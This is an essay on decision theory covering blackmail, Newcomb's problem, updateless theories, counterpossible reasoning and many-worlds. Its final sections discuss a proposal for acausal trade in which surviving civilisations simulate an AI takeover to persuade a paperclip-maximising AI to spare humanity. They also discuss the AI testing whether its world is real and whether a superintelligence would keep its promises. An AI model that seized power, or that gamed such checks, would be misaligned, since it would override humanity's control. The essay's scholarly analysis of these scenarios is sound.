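Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the same separation against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. Parfit imagines that a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens a safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats have become useless. While the drug lasts, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts contributes nothing to the plan, and it is hard to believe that burning them is rational just because it results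 from a useful state of mind.

Parfit's other case is very like Bomb. Two men are on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off explosives to make the other his slave. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. He later added the condition that the disposition must still seem to have made the man's life go better on the whole. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had saved the man's life some years before, so that keeping the coconut meets the condition but still kills him.

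Gauthier could narrow his claim further and defend only dispositions that are useful at the time of acting. But then he could no longer defend keeping a promise after one has received everything one will get in return, which is the hitchhiker's position at the cash machine.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Defenders of functional and updateless decision theory reply that agents who follow these theories end up better off, and that a theory of rational choice is of little use if it leaves its followers poor. The usual example is *Newcomb's problem*. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a predictor predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. If she is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

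In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis defends people who take both boxes by arguing that they never had the option of a million, because it was already absent when they chose. The riches were "reserved for the irrational". He would have liked to show that a predictor could penalize the followers of any decision theory in this way, so that ending up poor would not show that someone had chosen irrationally. He considered a predictor who announces that she will reward whichever choice evidential decision theory condemns. But if she promises a million for a choice, that theory recommends it, so the case contradicts itself. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff.

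A numerical example of blackmail shows what they disagree about. Suppose 1,000 people would pay a blackmailer and 1,000 would refuse. The blackmailer judges them correctly 99% of the time and threatens only those he expects to pay. Paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $50,000.

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number threatened | 990 | 10 |
| Average loss in the whole group | $990 | $500 |
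| Average loss among those threatened | $1,000 | $50,000 |

Refusers do better in the second row and far worse in the third. A parent choosing a character for a child should look at the second row, but a person who has received the letter is already in the third, and refusing won't move her to the second. Schwarz thinks it is fairer to take each decision problem as it stands, however people came to face it, and see which theory gives better results. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test.

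The advantage in the second row also depends on which other agents exist. Someone might punish functional decision theorists for their theory, or give a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, since the result depends on what is already in the closed box. *Richness and rationality* likewise argues that the appeal to riches doesn't settle the dispute. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a character who takes both boxes comes to think that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, rather than how much she has. By that measure, someone who takes only the closed box has passed up $1,000, whatever the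 predictor gave her.

### Choosing in advance to become such an agent

The other reply starts from the causal theory itself. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet blackmailers, drivers and Omega would see that she will do better if she becomes someone who refuses blackmailers and pays the others. If she could make herself that way by pressing a button, she would. It seems odd to keep calling these acts irrational when, by her own theory, she should arrange to do them.

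Parfit discusses a similar argument of Gauthier's and reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that also applies here. Suppose that, according to theory S, we should believe a rival theory, G. If S is true, G is false, since they conflict. If S is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to S. Either way, this doesn't show that G is true. Parfit adds an example in which a demon rewards people for believing that nobody can act rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The belief would still be false, even though people would benefit from holding it.

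The button also gives the reply less support than it needs. A causal agent presses it because of what pressing it will cause, so she has a reason to change her response only to predictions made after she presses it. In Bomb, the predictor was already long dead. Unless the woman could have bound herself while the predictor was still at work, her causal theory would never have given her a reason to become someone who takes the left box.

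If she can bind herself in time, she doesn't have to change theories. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a commitment removes options. Someone who has really committed to paying the driver has no choice left at the cash machine, so her theory can't go wrong there. If she only made a resolution that she can still break, she still has to decide whether to break it, and the fact that she was wise to make it doesn't settle whether she should keep it.

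The first reply shows that certain people do well, and the second shows that a causal agent may have reason to become one of them. Neither shows that the later act is rational, since it may just be a drawback of being that kind of person.

Schwarz suggests that people could get most of the benefit without an unusual decision theory by caring about different things. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit does what he most wants when he refuses to pay, and blackmailers avoid him. The climbers could be saved in the same way. They lose 0.001 by leaving the emergency food and going hungry. If keeping the rule of the hut is worth 0.002 to them for its own sake, leaving the food is the better act even by causal standards, and even after they hear on the radio that nobody is coming. Their pilot would have been right to fly for them. However, people can't take up pride or honour the night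 before they need it, and Schwarz says his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He accepts this because he thinks such problems practically never come up.

### Before or after the news

Updateless agents use evidence too, so the disagreement is not about whether to use it. MacAskill argued roughly the opposite, using the example of someone choosing a sandwich. She expects to prefer avocado to hummus, but tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that if she maximised utility by her original expectations, she would have to order avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by her original expectations was to taste both and order whichever she liked. An updateless agent therefore orders hummus like everybody else, since her order has no effect on the branch where she likes avocado.

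When a prediction links the branches, as in Bomb, the two sides disagree about which estimate of the branches should count. The causal theorist uses her current one, because her earlier estimate was a guess about something she has since found out, and her earlier self had no stake in the outcome that she lacks now. The updateless theorist uses the earlier one, because she can compare whole policies only from that position, and because an agent who drops a policy whenever following it would hurt her never really had it. Each can accuse the other of assuming what needs proof. The updateless theorist also has to say which earlier estimate to use. The woman in Bomb could use her estimate from before she read the note or from before she knew there was a predictor, and she might find a different policy best in each case.

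Two climbers in the hut could agree about the pilot's rule, the accuracy of his forecast and the cloud that grounded him, and agree that no one else could use the food, but still disagree about whether to open the tin. The one who would open it is asking what is best now, while the one who would leave it on the shelf is asking what was best before the radio came on.

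## What if survival was logically impossible all along?

The climber who leaves the tin on the shelf is thinking back to a time when the cloud might still have lifted. Other plans depend on facts that could never have been different. Suppose a besieged town has captured the enemy's coded orders and will survive only if its mathematicians find a quick way to break the code. Whether a quick method exists is not a matter of luck. If none exists, a branch in which the town finds one is mathematically impossible.

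The hut's locker of spare fuel, which opens only if a remote digit of pi is even, is a case like this. Suppose the climbers have a 2% chance of survival if they leave the locker alone. If they dig it out of the ice and it opens, their chance rises to 6%. If it stays shut, the wasted effort lowers their chance to 1%. With a 50% credence that the digit is even, digging gives them a 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5% chance, so they should dig. The same is true at any credence above 20%, and the calculation would be the same if a hidden coin controlled the lock.

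If the digit is odd, digging could never have helped, but the climbers don't know whether it is odd. Most people who fear that a catastrophe can't be prevented are in the same position. A researcher who wonders whether any method could control a very capable AI can treat the open question as a card player treats a face-down card. Giving weight to the alternative becomes a problem when someone already knows the answer.

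### Omega and a digit of pi

Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to his post about Omega and the coin. The stakes are the same, but an even digit replaces tails. Omega tells a woman that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, so it asks her for the $100. Before she works out the digit, she has no reason to think an even digit is more likely than an odd one, so an updateless agent pays, as with the coin.

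The climbers could face the same choice. Imagine that their pilot flies only if a certain digit is even, and only for people who would leave the emergency food even after learning that the digit is odd. Before they know the digit, leaving the food is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.001, or almost a half. If they then calculate that the digit is odd and still leave the food, they go hungry for the sake of a rescue that was always mathematically impossible.

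To play this game, Omega has to work out what someone would do if a digit were different. Nesov explains how it could, using the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Suppose a person's decision procedure is a short program that calculates the digit and pays if it is odd. Omega wants to know whether she would pay if the digit were even. Running the program as written only shows that she pays when it is odd. So Omega replaces the program's check for oddness with "false" and runs the edited version, which keeps the money. This involves no contradiction, because the edited version is a different program.

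A reader asked what would happen if Omega used the number 1 instead of a digit of pi. The reader thought there was no objective answer to what anyone would do if 1 were even, so Omega's verdict would depend on how Omega was built. A person who knew those details could rewrite her own procedure to win the prize. By contrast, if Omega only told people that a digit was even, anyone could run those people's procedures on that message and see how they would respond.

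The reply was that a remote digit of pi has little to do with the rest of a person's knowledge. Everything the program contains about the digit comes from one calculation, so Omega can tell what to cut. Whether 1 is even affects far more of her beliefs, so cutting it out would be much harder.

Another commenter thought that the woman could pay without supposing anything impossible. If Omega makes predictions by running edited copies of people, then someone who calculates that the digit is even can't tell whether it really is or whether she is an edited copy. She should therefore act as if she doesn't know. Like the suggestion that the woman facing the bomb may be a simulation, this argument implies that she might be in a branch that seemed ruled out. The argument fails if she can be sure of her own arithmetic.

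*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that an agent who wants to stay consistent would need a "logical prior", a fixed set of starting credences in mathematical statements. She would then pay even if the digit were as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter on the post objected that the game is undefined for someone who checks the digit. Omega needs to know what she would do after verifying that the digit is even, but if it is odd, she could not have verified that.

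It is also unclear what the fixed credences should be. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* notes that they depend on how Omega picks its question. Each digit from 0 to 9 seems to be about equally common in pi, but the first digit of an enormous number, such as a tall tower of exponents, is 1 about 30% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. Suppose Omega offers $500 if the digit is 1 and asks for $100 otherwise. If Omega uses the first digit of such a number, a policy of paying is worth 0.3 × $500 − 0.7 × $100, or $80. If it uses a digit of pi, the same policy is worth 0.1 × $500 − 0.9 × $100, a loss of $40. So to choose a policy, she needs a view about how Omega picks its questions as well as about the mathematics.

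### What would follow from a false digit?

Any agent who gives weight to the impossible branch has to know what would happen in it, such as whether the locker would have opened if the digit had been even. The usual account of such counterfactual sentences comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, "If the aircraft had come, its crew would have seen the fire" is true if the crew saw the fire in all the possible worlds most like ours in which the aircraft came.

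But if the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even. With no worlds to check, there are no exceptions, so any sentence of the form "If the digit had been even, X would have happened" counts as true. That includes both the claim that the locker would have opened and the claim that it would have stayed shut, so such sentences can't help someone compare two policies.

Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* and derives it from simple assumptions. Whether B would be true if A were true should depend only on which of the worlds where A is true are also worlds where B is true. If A is true in no world, it can't matter what B is, so sentences of this kind are either all true or all false. "If A were true, A would be true" is surely true, so they are all true.

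Williamson denies that this makes such sentences trivial. On his view, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. But Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing that sentence, because he had no right to rely on it until he had proved the theorem. Williamson compares the sentence about Fermat to "Every golden mountain is a valley", which counts as true in modern logic because no golden mountain is an exception. The golden mountain sentence sounds false to most people at first, but students of logic learn to ignore that reaction.

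Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, think the first reaction to the counterfactuals is correct. They add *impossible worlds* to the possible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives two definitions: ways the world absolutely could not be, or worlds where the laws of logic fail. Berto and colleagues give each impossible world a list of the sentences that are true there, which can be inconsistent. A counterfactual with an impossible "if" part can then be false in the normal way, because its second half is false in one of the relevant worlds. They also suggest excluding impossible worlds whenever the "if" part is possible, so that ordinary counterfactuals work as before.

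The two sides disagree about an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. A teacher asks a pupil what 5 + 7 is, and the pupil says 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, would the pupil have been right? Most people say no, because 11 isn't 13. Williamson thinks the case for yes is equally strong. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and if we kept subtracting, 0 would be 1, so a pupil with 0 right answers would have 1.

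Berto and colleagues reply that Williamson holds the rules of subtraction fixed in his argument, and that someone who supposes 5 + 7 to be 13 usually shouldn't hold them fixed. What people hold fixed depends on the context. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and keep the rest of arithmetic to reach a contradiction. But if they were discussing what the physical world would be like with a largest prime, they couldn't keep all the rest of arithmetic.

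Williamson also tries to explain why some of these sentences seem false. He thinks people who accept "If A were true, B would be true" automatically reject "If A were true, B would be false". Berto and colleagues answer that "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. People who reject both sentences can't be rejecting either one because they accept the other.

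Their reply allows the question about the locker to have a sensible answer, which depends on what the climbers hold fixed. If they keep the workings of the lock and change only the digit, the locker opens. If they also keep the definition of pi and the rest of arithmetic, they get a contradiction, from which they can derive anything. People in a conversation can usually tell which facts to keep, but a formal decision theory needs a rule for choosing them.

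### An agent with only one possible choice

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show that the problem also arises outside odd games about pi. They consider an agent that is a program and must choose an action in a world that is also a program. Because everything in this world is deterministic, the agent can output only one action. Any other output is logically impossible, just as it is logically impossible for a digit of pi to be different. But to choose well, the agent has to ask what would happen if it took each action, including the ones it can't take.

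Their main example is a game between two identical programs that can't communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and cares only about its own payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist holds the other program's choice fixed. If it cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she defects. But identical programs must make the same choice, which rules out the outcomes worth 0 and 3. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so Soares and Fallenstein want a method that leads to cooperation.

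Their first attempt uses a graph. An ordinary causal graph would show the two actions as separate points with no arrow between them. Soares and Fallenstein add a point for the algorithm that both programs run, with an arrow to each action. The agent sets this point to "cooperate", follows the arrows to find the payoff, and then does the same for "defect". The graph can also represent an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4.

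The graph is hard to draw because an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if someone had disguised it or written it in another programming language. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a machine is running. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes his example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the calculator works out each answer and then negates it, but if people there read the sign the opposite way, it runs the same algorithm as ours.

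A further problem is how a change to one algorithm should affect others that never refer to it but tend to give the same output. Soares and Fallenstein know of no rule for this.

The second attempt avoids graphs by searching for proofs. The agent has a complete description of the world program, including itself, and lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a proof, for each action, that if it takes that action, it will get that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Against its twin, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates, without locating its twin in the world.

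No real computer could run this method, because it would need to know whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates. Soares and Fallenstein intend it only as a definition of the best choice. But it has trouble with chance, since an agent may be unable to prove that an action leads to any one outcome. It can also fail in simple cases, because in formal logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we apply the method to a program that always chooses Low. We can prove that this program doesn't choose Med, so we can also prove that if it chooses Med, it gets 3. If the method considers Med before High, it picks Med as the best action.

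### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* also discusses, this kind of reasoning leads an agent to choose against its own interests. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It looks for proofs about what it would get from each and takes the one with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it first finds a proof of statement S: "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0."

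The agent takes the five. Since it doesn't take the ten, the second half of S is vacuously true, as "If I take the ten, I get a million dollars" would be. The agent has made no logical error, but it has $5 less than it could have had.

Such a proof can exist before the agent has chosen because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a suitable set of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. If S is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. S is then true, because the agent gets $5 and leaves the ten. The axioms can prove this about the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. Whether a particular agent takes the five for this reason depends on details such as the order in which it searches for proofs.

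Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids the trap when it evaluates its own choice, because it searches for the best outcome first. If the axioms could prove that the agent won't take some action, they could also prove that taking it leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take it, contradicting the proof, or find another action that really does lead to the best outcome.

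This solution doesn't extend to an agent who has to weigh chances, as people facing a catastrophe do. She wants to know what payoff to expect given that she takes the ten. If she is certain that she won't take it, that condition has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. One remedy is to choose at random once in every thousand decisions, so that she always has some chance of taking either note and can learn from experience what each is worth. But nobody can learn this way about an act that people can try only once, such as a last attempt to prevent extinction.

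### Credences in unproved statements

Soares and Fallenstein thought a good theory of logical uncertainty might help, but there wasn't one when they wrote. The ordinary laws of probability require a credence of 100% in every logical truth, and philosophers usually extend this to mathematics. By that standard, the climbers were wrong to give the locker a 50% chance of opening, because the definition of pi determines the digit. Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking which digit of pi is in position 10^100. Someone who can't calculate it should presumably give each of the ten digits a credence of about 10%.

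*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns credences like these. It works like a stock market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the program's credence in the statement. Many simple trading programs look for patterns to exploit, and the market sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one remote digit of pi after another, a trader could make such profits by selling those shares. So unless some fast program can predict the digits, the prices settle near 10 cents, and each moves to $0 or $1 when someone works out the digit. The program is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that an agent can have reasonable credences in statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

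Credences of this kind are all the climbers need to decide whether to dig out the locker, but they are much less useful once the climbers know that the digit is odd. Suppose the climbers keep a one-in-a-million credence that it is even, and ask how likely the pilot is to fly if it is even. Nearly all of their remaining doubt is about their own calculation, so the answer is what they should expect if they have made a mistake. Logical induction doesn't provide an account of what would have happened if the digit really had been even, which is what they wanted to know.

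### Does the question have an answer?

Critics say that nothing could determine what would happen in a logically impossible case. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, functional decision theory therefore gives no advice. To follow the theory, an agent has to know how other algorithms would change if hers had a different output. If a predictor runs an exact copy of her algorithm, the copy's output changes too, but most predictors would use something cruder. Suppose her algorithm in fact takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In the impossible case where it takes both, would the predictor's cruder algorithm have predicted that? The post finds nothing that would make either answer correct.

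She could instead use her ordinary credences and ask what she would expect the predictor to have done if she learned that she takes both boxes. But then she would also count mere correlations, such as one between her choice and a genetic test result, and under the theory she should ignore those.

Schwarz raises another problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they suppose something impossible and accept whatever follows. If functional decision theorists did the same, they could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the closed box empty, and also that it would put a million dollars and a round square inside. If they avoid this by refusing to draw some of the conclusions, their credences break the laws of probability. They remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

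He asks why they don't suppose something possible, such as being the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents could exist, so this involves no contradiction. The climbers could likewise suppose that they are people who leave the food. But this doesn't tell them how to suppose that the digit is even. Nesov's post suggests doing that by treating the *position* of the digit as random. Omega asked about position 10,000, where the digit is even, but could have asked about position 10,001, where it is odd, without any change to arithmetic. This works if someone picked the question from a list. It doesn't help the besieged town, whose survival depends on one mathematical fact that nobody picked.

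Defenders can point out that people already reason about impossible cases and often agree on the results. Soares and Fallenstein's example concerns the unproved conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which says roughly that some problems have no quick solution even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly. If P did equal NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. That would still seem true after someone proved the conjecture, even though we would then know that P could not equal NP. So at least some counterlogicals appear to have definite answers. Still, Soares and Fallenstein concede that a satisfactory general method may not exist, and that some of their questions may not even be meaningful.

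The encryption example is also unusually easy. We know how a thief would use a fast method to read private messages, so we can trace the effects of the false supposition. We have no similar account of how a false supposition about one person's algorithm would affect a predictor's cruder one, or the decisions of people in a branch that survives.

In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) sort impossibilities into kinds, arguing that earlier systems treat them too much alike. If a system evaluates the supposition that gold has atomic number 50 in worlds where logic may fail, we may be unable to conclude that gold would still be a metal. Huang and Wen therefore use three layers of worlds. Worlds in the first layer are possible in the ordinary sense. Worlds in the second break necessary truths about the nature of things, such as that water is H₂O, but still obey classical logic.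 In the third, logic itself can fail. We can still draw logical conclusions from a supposition that belongs to either of the first two layers. In the stronger of their two systems, every supposition is true in at least one world, so no counterfactual is true merely because its supposition is true in none.

Huang and Wen's formal language doesn't include arithmetic, so it doesn't settle which layer contains a false digit of pi. We might put it in the second layer if we think mathematics could fail while logic held. The climbers could then reason about an even digit in the normal way, once they had decided which other parts of mathematics would have to change. If we count arithmetic as part of logic, the false digit belongs in the third layer, where each sentence can be true or false regardless of the others. There, the even digit brings the aircraft in one model but not in another, and both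 models satisfy all the axioms.

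## If other branches are real, could the survivors in them help the doomed?

If the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is right, other histories, called Everett branches, really exist, and humanity may survive in some of them even if it dies in ours. Some people conclude that a catastrophe matters less if somebody survives it in another branch. Others hope that the survivors could help those who don't survive.

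How much comfort either thought offers depends on how much branch weight the survivors have. A person's credence in survival doesn't tell her that.

### Why a 20% chance may not mean 20% of branches

Suppose heavy rain is coming to a town below a dam. The dam will hold if the formula its designer used is correct. An engineer has studied the formula and is 80% confident that it overstates the strength of wet clay, so she gives the dam about a 20% chance of holding.

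A faulty formula gives the same wrong answer in every branch where someone uses it, no matter which radioactive atoms decay there. If the dam designer's formula is faulty, the dam will break in nearly all the branches that have split off since the designer used it. Lucky weather might save the town in a few of them.

| | Formula correct (20% credence) | Formula faulty (80% credence) |
|---|---|---|
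| Share of branches where the dam holds | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The engineer's credence that the dam will hold is 0.2 × 99.9% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 20%. But the dam doesn't hold in 20% of branches in either case. It holds in 99.9% of them if the formula is correct and 0.1% if it is faulty. If the dam breaks, she can be almost certain that the formula was faulty, which means the town drowns in 999 branches for every one in which it survives. If a quantum lottery with a 20% chance of success had decided the dam's fate, the town would drown in only four branches for every one in which it survived.

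Soares makes the same point about AI. Someone may be 50% confident that humanity can make advanced AI act as people intend, because she can't tell whether the problem is easy enough to solve without much planning or coordination, or far too hard for that. But the difficulty of a problem in computer science doesn't vary from branch to branch, so if this one is too hard, nearly all the branches that resemble ours are lost.

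### Does it help that somebody survives?

David Lewis believed that every possible world exists as fully as ours does, so he had to answer an extreme version of the comforting thought. On his view, the total happiness and suffering across all worlds is the same whatever anyone does. That seems to leave no reason to rescue a drowning child, since children like her will drown in some worlds and live in others regardless.

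Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that people normally care about those around them and about not doing wrong themselves, and don't aim to improve the total good across all worlds. He granted that the argument would trouble someone who did want to maximise that total, but he thought an ethics covering everyone in our own world was already universal enough.

Everett branches share a past, so they don't raise this problem in the same form. If the townspeople strengthen the dam today, it will be stronger in nearly all the branches that split off tomorrow. So even someone who cares equally about people in every branch has a reason to strengthen it.

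A person who believes in many worlds still needs a way to compare choices that each leave some survivors. Suppose she must choose between two medical treatments, and a quantum event will decide whether the one she picks works. One would save her in branches with 90% of the weight, the other in branches with 10%. She survives in some branches either way, so she can't choose on that basis. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2004 that such a person should care about her future branches in proportion to their weight. On that view, the first treatment is nine times as good, just as it would be if only one outcome were going to happen.

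Counting branches instead of weighing them would lead to strange advice. A doctor could increase the number of branches where the patient survives by running a thousand quantum measurements after each successful treatment, but this would not help anybody.

*Quantum immortality* is the idea that a person should expect to always find herself alive, because she will never experience the branches where she is dead. Lewis took it seriously in a 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, and thought it would be terrible news if true. Suppose a quantum device kills its user in branches with 99% of the weight, maims her in 0.9% and leaves her unharmed in 0.1%. If she ignores the branches where she dies, she should expect to be maimed, since the branches where she is maimed hold 90% of the remaining weight. After enough dangers of this kind, hardly any of her surviving selves would be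 in good health.

Alexey Turchin and James Miller have applied the idea to extinction from AI. If it were right, people who expect an AI to kill everyone should still expect to find themselves alive afterwards, though they would have no reason to expect a normal life. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares said that he thinks people should anticipate oblivion. If someone insists that nobody can experience death, he would tell her to expect something very odd, perhaps that aliens have bought a copy of her brain. He also compared the subject to seatbelt advice, saying that even if anthropic immortality were real, he would still want people to buckle up so that a crash didn't carry them into the unknown, far from their friends and family.

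Someone who cares about branches in proportion to their weight can also object that a woman who trusts the quantum device leaves her children without a mother in branches with 99% of the weight, and that her survival in the other 1% does nothing for the children in those branches.

### An offer to an AI that has won

Survivors could do more for people in doomed branches if they could offer something in exchange for those people's rescue. Nothing can travel between branches that have split, so any deal would have to be an *acausal trade*, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of the other. Matolcsi's 2024 post proposes such a trade. Rolf Nelson had raised the idea on the SL4 message board in 2007, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later mentioned it as "anthropic capture".

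The plan starts in a branch where humanity builds an advanced AI that does what people want, and then settles a large part of the universe. These survivors spend a little of their wealth simulating civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the survivors can use real planets under a false sky, watched by tiny robots. When an AI seizes power in one of these civilisations, the survivors observe how it treats its humans.

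To earn a reward, an AI must keep anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it is smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it meets these conditions, the survivors reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is real, the survivors stop it, and it gets at most a server to run on.

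Now suppose an AI really does seize power, in a branch where humanity has failed. It can predict that survivors elsewhere may be running such simulations, and it can't tell whether it is in one. Suppose that all it wants is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips, a standard example of a goal that leaves no room for people. Its options look like this:

| | It is simulated | It is in a real takeover |
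|---|---|---|
| Spare the humans | gains 10 planets | loses 1 planet |
| Use Earth for paperclips | gains nothing | loses nothing |

If q is the AI's credence that it is simulated, sparing the humans is worth 10q − (1 − q) planets. This is a gain of 4.5 planets at q = 50% and a loss of 0.89 at q = 1%. The AI breaks even when q is one in eleven, about 9%. The survivors could still persuade an AI with a credence of 1% by raising the reward from 10 planets to 200. Sparing the humans would then be worth 2 − 0.99, or about one planet.

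The AI may give up more than one planet by leaving Earth habitable, because doing so could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi also allows for aliens who might claim some of it first, and estimates that the AI would lose at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources per year of delay. He thinks the survivors could compensate the AI for that loss.

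The offer does less for people who die during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number killed. But he admits that an AI racing its rivals would care far more about winning than about a few planets, so it might still use weapons of mass destruction.

### Could anyone rely on the AI?

If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them, and no reason to spend a substantial fraction of the universe on people. Matolcsi's plan would require far less than that, and it depends on the AI changing its own code while it is still unsure whether its world is real. If the change works, the AI has no decision left to make when it later concludes that its world is real. It may be hard to make a change that lasts through every future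 version of the AI, but Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed.

The AI might also dismiss the whole argument. Matolcsi imagines it refusing to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He doubts that such an AI could carry out the complicated plot needed to take over the world, but notes that some people are shrewd about politics and would never act on an argument about simulations.

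One reader thought that an AI might have to consider too many other possible simulators. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips could win in its own branch and then simulate young AIs, rewarding those that made paperclips. Matolcsi answered that humans have an unusual interest in Earth. Some would give up many planets to save it, whereas an AI that sees Earth as one more planet's worth of material has no reason to outbid them.

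Another reader objected that anybody could manipulate an AI so open to offers from unseen simulators. In the post, Matolcsi hopes that an AI that cares only about its own survival might even hand the world to a successor that serves humanity, in return for a guarantee that the original AI would live. But other simulators could make demands of the same AI, and Matolcsi later agreed that this more ambitious bargain was less likely to work.

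### What the survivors can afford

The survivors can't make the offer attractive just by running more simulations. Suppose branches where humanity survives have one billionth of the weight of branches where it fails. Each surviving civilisation runs a million simulations and offers ten planets in each. An AI that simply counted copies would think it was a million times as likely to be simulated as real, and would accept. But an AI that weighted the branches would multiply the ten million planets offered in total by one billionth, and value the offer at a hundredth of a planet. That is less than the one planet it would give up by accepting.

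In general, let w be the weight of the surviving branches and d the weight of the lost ones. If each surviving civilisation pays out P planets in total, and sparing the humans costs the AI c planets, the trade benefits the AI only if

w × P > d × c.

Soares therefore argued that the number of simulations does not matter. Matolcsi agreed that an AI of this kind would be indifferent between receiving ten planets a million times and receiving ten million planets once. He would still run many simulations, because they take few resources and the first AI to take over may not reason so carefully.

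The price rises quickly as survivors become rarer:

| Lost branches for each surviving one, by weight | Planets the survivors must offer to save one |
|---|---|
| 4 | more than 4 |
| 999 | more than 999 |
| 1 million | more than 1 million |
| 2⁷⁵ | more than 38 billion trillion |

The last row is Soares's case in which survival depends on 75 coincidences, each with even odds. He estimated that survivors this rare would struggle to get back even one star in exchange for all the matter they had.

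The difference between credence and branch weight matters most here. An AI can't treat a 20% credence in human success as if humans survived in one branch for every four in which they failed, because it has just watched them fail. Their failure, like the broken dam, is evidence that they were in the hard case, where few branches have survivors.

Matolcsi thinks Soares should also consider survivors whose history split from ours much earlier, not just people who were in our position last year. If the split happened 200 years ago, different people have been born and different governments have dealt with AI, and a larger share of those civilisations may have succeeded. Soares agreed that survivors are more common in branches that split off earlier, and said that 75 quantum events 50 years ago would very likely have been enough to change the outcome.

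But he pointed out that survivors in branches that split from ours earlier would have more people to rescue. Survivors who split from us recently would think of us almost as themselves, but there are hardly any of them. Survivors whose history split from ours in the nineteenth century may be far more common, but they would also have to consider all the other doomed civilisations that descend from the same period. Matolcsi replied that an earlier split adds survivors as well as doomed civilisations, and that how much each survivor must give up depends only on the ratio between the two.

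### Whom should the survivors pay?

The survivors would have to guess what the AI in each lost branch wanted. Soares suggested that one AI might build giant gold obelisks, while the next might have some other goal. A reader calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of AI, and the survivors could never compensate them all.

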